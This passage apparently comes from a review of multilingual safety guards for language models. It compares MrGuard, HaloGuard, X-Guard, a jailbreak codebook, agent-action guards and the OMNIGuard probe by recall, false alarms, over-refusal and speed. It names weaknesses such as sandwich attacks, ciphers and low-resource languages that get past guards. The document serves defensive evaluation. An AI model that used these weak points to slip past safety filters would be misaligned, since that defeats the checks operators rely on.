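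In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter guard to explain its verdict in the language of the prompt, so a Hindi-speaking moderator can check its reasoning on a Hindi prompt. But when they stopped rewarding the guard for matching the prompt's language, it wrote mostly in English and scored slightly higher on two of three tests.

MrGuard's F1 on MultiJail was 97.4% in its training languages and 96.2% in others. On sandwich attacks made from the MultiJail prompts, its average F1 fell only from 96.5% to 92.4%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1% to 8.7%. But MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged every odd mixture of languages would also score well.

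*HaloGuard 1.0* does report false alarms for each group of languages. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful training examples, and the guard learned to treat other scripts as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject and translated both. On PolyGuard's test set of 17 languages, the new guard's F1 was 86.1% with 0.8 billion parameters and 88.0% with 4 billion, compared with 87.1% for the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard. The next table shows the rates of false alarms and misses for each version.

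| Languages | 0.8B: harmless flagged (%) | 0.8B: harmful missed (%) | 4B: harmless flagged (%) | 4B: harmful missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

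A guard that flags more than half of the harmless requests in a language is useless as a filter for that language, even if it misses few attacks. The English figures are uncertain because the report's text gives a false alarm rate of 4.3% for the smaller version, while the table gives 22.1%. The table also has no row for the seven African languages in the training data, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic.

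Translating first could be the better choice for some of these languages. X-Guard was 85% accurate in Hindi and 81% in Thai, compared with 73% and 75% for Llama Guard. Both languages have reasonably good translators, while the guards that read them directly make many mistakes. Translating first seems to be the worse choice for French and Spanish, where the guards are strong and X-Guard's translator only added errors.

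### Matching requests to known attacks

A simpler kind of filter compares each request with a codebook, a fixed list of known attacks. Alanova and colleagues collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and used a multilingual embedding model to turn each into a list of 1,024 numbers. Such a model gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages, so the system does not have to translate anything. If f(x) is the list for a new request x, and c is the list for an entry in the codebook, both scaled to length 1, then:

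score = the largest value of f(x)ᵀc over all entries c

The system blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. Alanova and colleagues tested this in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and measured recall with at most 1% of harmless prompts flagged. On a benchmark made up mostly of stock jailbreak templates, recall was 91.9% in English and between 78.5% and 87.7% in the other languages. On Aegis 2.0, which contains more varied harmful text, recall was between 3.3% and 6.4%.

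English had the lowest recall on Aegis 2.0, so language was not the main problem. A harmful request whose wording differs from everything in the codebook gets through in any language. Lowering the threshold would help little, since the AUROC on this benchmark was only about 0.6. A codebook may still be useful as a first filter that takes little compute, because many attackers copy published jailbreaks.

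### Guards that watch an agent

Some guards check what an AI agent is about to do, not just what a user asks. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps in which an agent was about to use a tool. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the correct label unchanged. Any changes in a guard's verdicts beyond its normal randomness were therefore due to the language of the request.

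The type of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless steps, by up to 5.0 percentage points. Some guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed more attacks, by up to 7.4 points (Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic). Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. When the team translated one request into Turkish, TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, blocked 92% of the steps that followed from it, up from 12%.

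The strongest closed guards changed by about one point at most. That is good evidence for German, French and Turkish, but not for low-resource languages. The team tested only one frontier guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Swahili and Amharic, and it gave the same verdicts when they removed the request. It was apparently judging the rest of the record, which was still in English.

The changes beyond normal randomness occurred at steps where the agent's notes repeated the original request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards were reacting to a mismatch between the two versions of the request. If so, translating the user's request into English before the guard sees it might remove much of the problem. They did not test this, but it is promising because only the request would need translating.

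### How a probe compares with guard models

OMNIGuard, the probe that reads the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, has a higher average accuracy than the guards that read text, but its lead comes entirely from benchmarks that contain almost no harmless text. Verma and colleagues report an average of 86.4% on six multilingual benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, the best of the other guards. The table separates the benchmarks with almost no harmless text from those that mix harmful and harmless text. It also includes two English toxicity sets that the team translated into other languages and ciphers.

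| Benchmark | Contents | OMNIGuard (%) | PolyGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Almost all harmful | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| RTP-LX | Almost all harmful | 94.6 | 83.9 |
| Aya Red-teaming | Almost all harmful | 94.3 | 90.3 |
| XSafety | Almost all harmful | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| Ukrainian toxicity | Mixed | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Thai toxicity | Mixed | 68.7 | 70.5 |
| Jigsaw toxicity, translated | Mixed | 76.7 | 78.3 |
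| Toxic Text, translated | Mixed | 75.1 | 76.5 |

(PolyGuard's Thai figure is derived from its average.) PolyGuard did better on all four mixed benchmarks. The differences are small, but they suggest that OMNIGuard catches more harmful prompts partly because it flags more prompts overall. Verma and colleagues also trained a version of PolyGuard on OMNIGuard's languages and ciphers. On both translated toxicity sets, this version did slightly better than OMNIGuard in languages and ciphers missing from the training data, although OMNIGuard's overall average was higher.

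OMNIGuard has a clearer advantage in speed. The paper lists 0.04 seconds for OMNIGuard, 4.85 for DuoGuard (the fastest separate guard) and 409.9 for PolyGuard. These times seem to cover all 520 prompts in AdvBench, since a guard of PolyGuard's size would not need nearly seven minutes for a single prompt. That is less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for OMNIGuard, about 9 milliseconds for DuoGuard and 0.8 seconds for PolyGuard.

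The time given for OMNIGuard includes only the probe. A chat model has to compute its hidden states anyway to answer, so the probe can reuse them. This works only if the developer can access those hidden states. To protect a closed model, a developer would have to run Llama-3.3-70B on every request to supply the probe, which would take far longer than running DuoGuard. Even for an open model, saving 9 milliseconds hardly matters when a reply takes seconds. The better argument against DuoGuard is its low accuracy, which averaged 54.6% on the six multilingual benchmarks.

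### No direct comparison

None of these papers tests a translate-then-filter pipeline and a hidden-state defence on the same prompts. Verma and colleagues gave every guard the original text, so their results do not show how well PolyGuard or Llama Guard would do with an English translation. Zhang and colleagues tested neither multilingual attacks nor hidden-state defences. X-Guard's 70.4% cannot be compared with OMNIGuard's 86.2% on natural languages, because the first was measured on chatbot answers and the second mostly on harmful prompts.

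Balani and Panda have already translated their harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes back into English to check their translations. Testing those English versions would show whether a guard separates the two groups better than a probe does in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. A fair test would use a different translator to translate back into English and compare recall at the same false alarm rate.

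The two approaches could also work together. A probe could select the requests to translate and filter, just as Anthropic's probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, so fewer requests would need translation.

The table compares these approaches with the defences that steer or retrain the model.

| Approach | Language coverage | Encodings | Over-refusal | Added time | Needs weights or hidden states? | Ease of audit |
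|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then filter (X-Guard) | 132 languages, with weak translation in many | Needs a separate decoder | Not reported separately | A translation and a guard check; no timings | No | Good: an English text and a written assessment |
| Decode, then filter (recover-and-reguard) | Not tested | 43% to 69% of requests still succeed with one of 11 disguises | 36% to 91% on OR-Bench-Hard | 1.9 times as long as a guard alone, with decoding | No | Good: a plain version of the request |
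| Guards that read the original (PolyGuard, CREST, MrGuard, HaloGuard) | Five training languages for MrGuard; 17 to 100 languages for the others | PolyGuard misses most ciphers; HaloGuard trains on some | Up to 69% in Indic languages for HaloGuard | About 0.8 seconds for PolyGuard; less for small guards | No | Good for MrGuard, which explains its verdicts; otherwise usually just a label |
| English codebook | Tested in four languages | Not tested | At most 1%, by choice of threshold | One embedding and a search; no timings | No | Good: shows the closest known attack |
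| Probe (OMNIGuard) | 53 languages | Unproven, for lack of harmless examples | Probably high for harmless look-alikes in low-resource languages | Under 1 millisecond | Yes | Poor: only a score |
| Steering with a gate | Main test in six low-resource languages | Not tested | 12.7% on everyday requests | 0.7% to 2.2% | Yes | Poor: a score and a changed hidden state |
| Safety training (LASA, MLC) | About ten languages in most tests | Only emoji, for LASA | Not measured | None for MLC; a small classifier for LASA | Yes | Poor for MLC; LASA's flag leaves a record |
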